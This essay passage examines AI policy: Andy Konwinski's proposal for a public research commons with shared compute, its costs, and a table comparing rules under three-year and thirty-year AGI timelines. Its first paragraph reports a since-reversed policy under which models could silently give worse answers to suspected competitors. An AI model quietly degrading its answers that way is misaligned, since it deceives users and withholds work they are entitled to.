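Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, proposes a "research commons" in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*. This shared facility would give scientists very large amounts of computing power and access to the best models without requiring them to work for a leading developer. Konwinski accepts that advanced AI could help people build biological weapons, but he objects to letting a few companies decide who may work on the technology. His example is an Anthropic policy under which its models could silently give worse answers to users who seemed to be training competing systems. Anthropic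 reversed the policy after criticism, but Konwinski objects that the company assumed the decision was its own to make.

Konwinski compares an AI commons to the internet, whose open standards let anyone build on it. The comparison is limited because an open standard costs almost nothing to copy, while two researchers can't use the same chip at once. A commons with 1% of the world's AI computing power in early 2026 would have had about 150,000 H100-equivalents, less than a tenth of what OpenAI was using. At $30,000 each, the chips alone would cost $4.5 billion. Konwinski admits that a commons couldn't match the largest developers' budgets, but thinks scarcity could push researchers towards methods those developers overlook.

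Publicly funded computing capacity might do little to reduce the power of infrastructure owners. If the government rented the capacity from Amazon or bought the chips from Nvidia, it would become another of their customers. Public ownership of the data center and long-term control over access would reduce the owners' power more than vouchers for cloud services would.

People worried about AGI might fear that a commons would add another competitor to the race. Konwinski replies that safety comes from finding and correcting errors, which requires more people to study advanced systems. That argument is convincing for research, but less so for releasing a model that could help someone make a weapon. The commons could let outside researchers study dangerous models on its own computers without letting them take copies away. It would also have to follow the same testing rules as companies.

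Companies could also pool resources, which *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists among the forms of cooperation that might reduce catastrophic risk. But a pool run by the leading developers would give competitors another reason to depend on them, unless outsiders could use it on the same terms.

### Three years or thirty

A reader commenting on Astral Codex Ten recalls that writers who consider AI a "normal" technology recommend quite different preparations from those suited to superintelligence, and asks what happens if progress is slow. The answer differs from one rule to another.

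| Rule | If AGI is three years away | If AGI is thirty years away |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting duties | Start now, with information companies already have | Keep them, and update what counts as a large cluster |
| Compute thresholds | Accept a rough line and test small developers quickly | Revise the line often, or it will reach ordinary companies |
| Licensing | Give officials a clear legal power to delay a dangerous model | Avoid a permanent system that incumbents learn to use against rivals |
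| Antitrust exemptions | Consider a narrow, temporary one if Congress can't set limits in time | Rely on guidance, since decades of coordination would do great harm |
| Public computing power | Rent capacity for safety research | Build publicly owned facilities |

Reporting duties are the simplest choice because they are useful whether AGI arrives early or late, and a government can change them easily. Published criteria, quick decisions and a right of appeal for early access are also sound in both cases, as is guidance that lets companies share warnings about dangerous behaviour.

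A broad antitrust exemption is mostly a bet on a short timeline. If AGI is three years away, even the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for could matter a great deal. If it's thirty years away, the companies might spend most of that time coordinating with little benefit to safety. A large public data centre is closer to the opposite bet, because planning and construction could take most of three years. If AGI arrived early, the data centre would still be useful, but mainly afterwards.

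Expiry dates can limit the harm from guessing wrong. If an exemption ended after three years unless Congress renewed it, its supporters would have to show that it had slowed dangerous work without raising prices or keeping competitors out. Lawmakers could also tie a licensing requirement to what a model can do in tests, such as carrying out a major cyberattack on its own. A company whose models never came close to that ability would not need a licence, however long AGI took to arrive.
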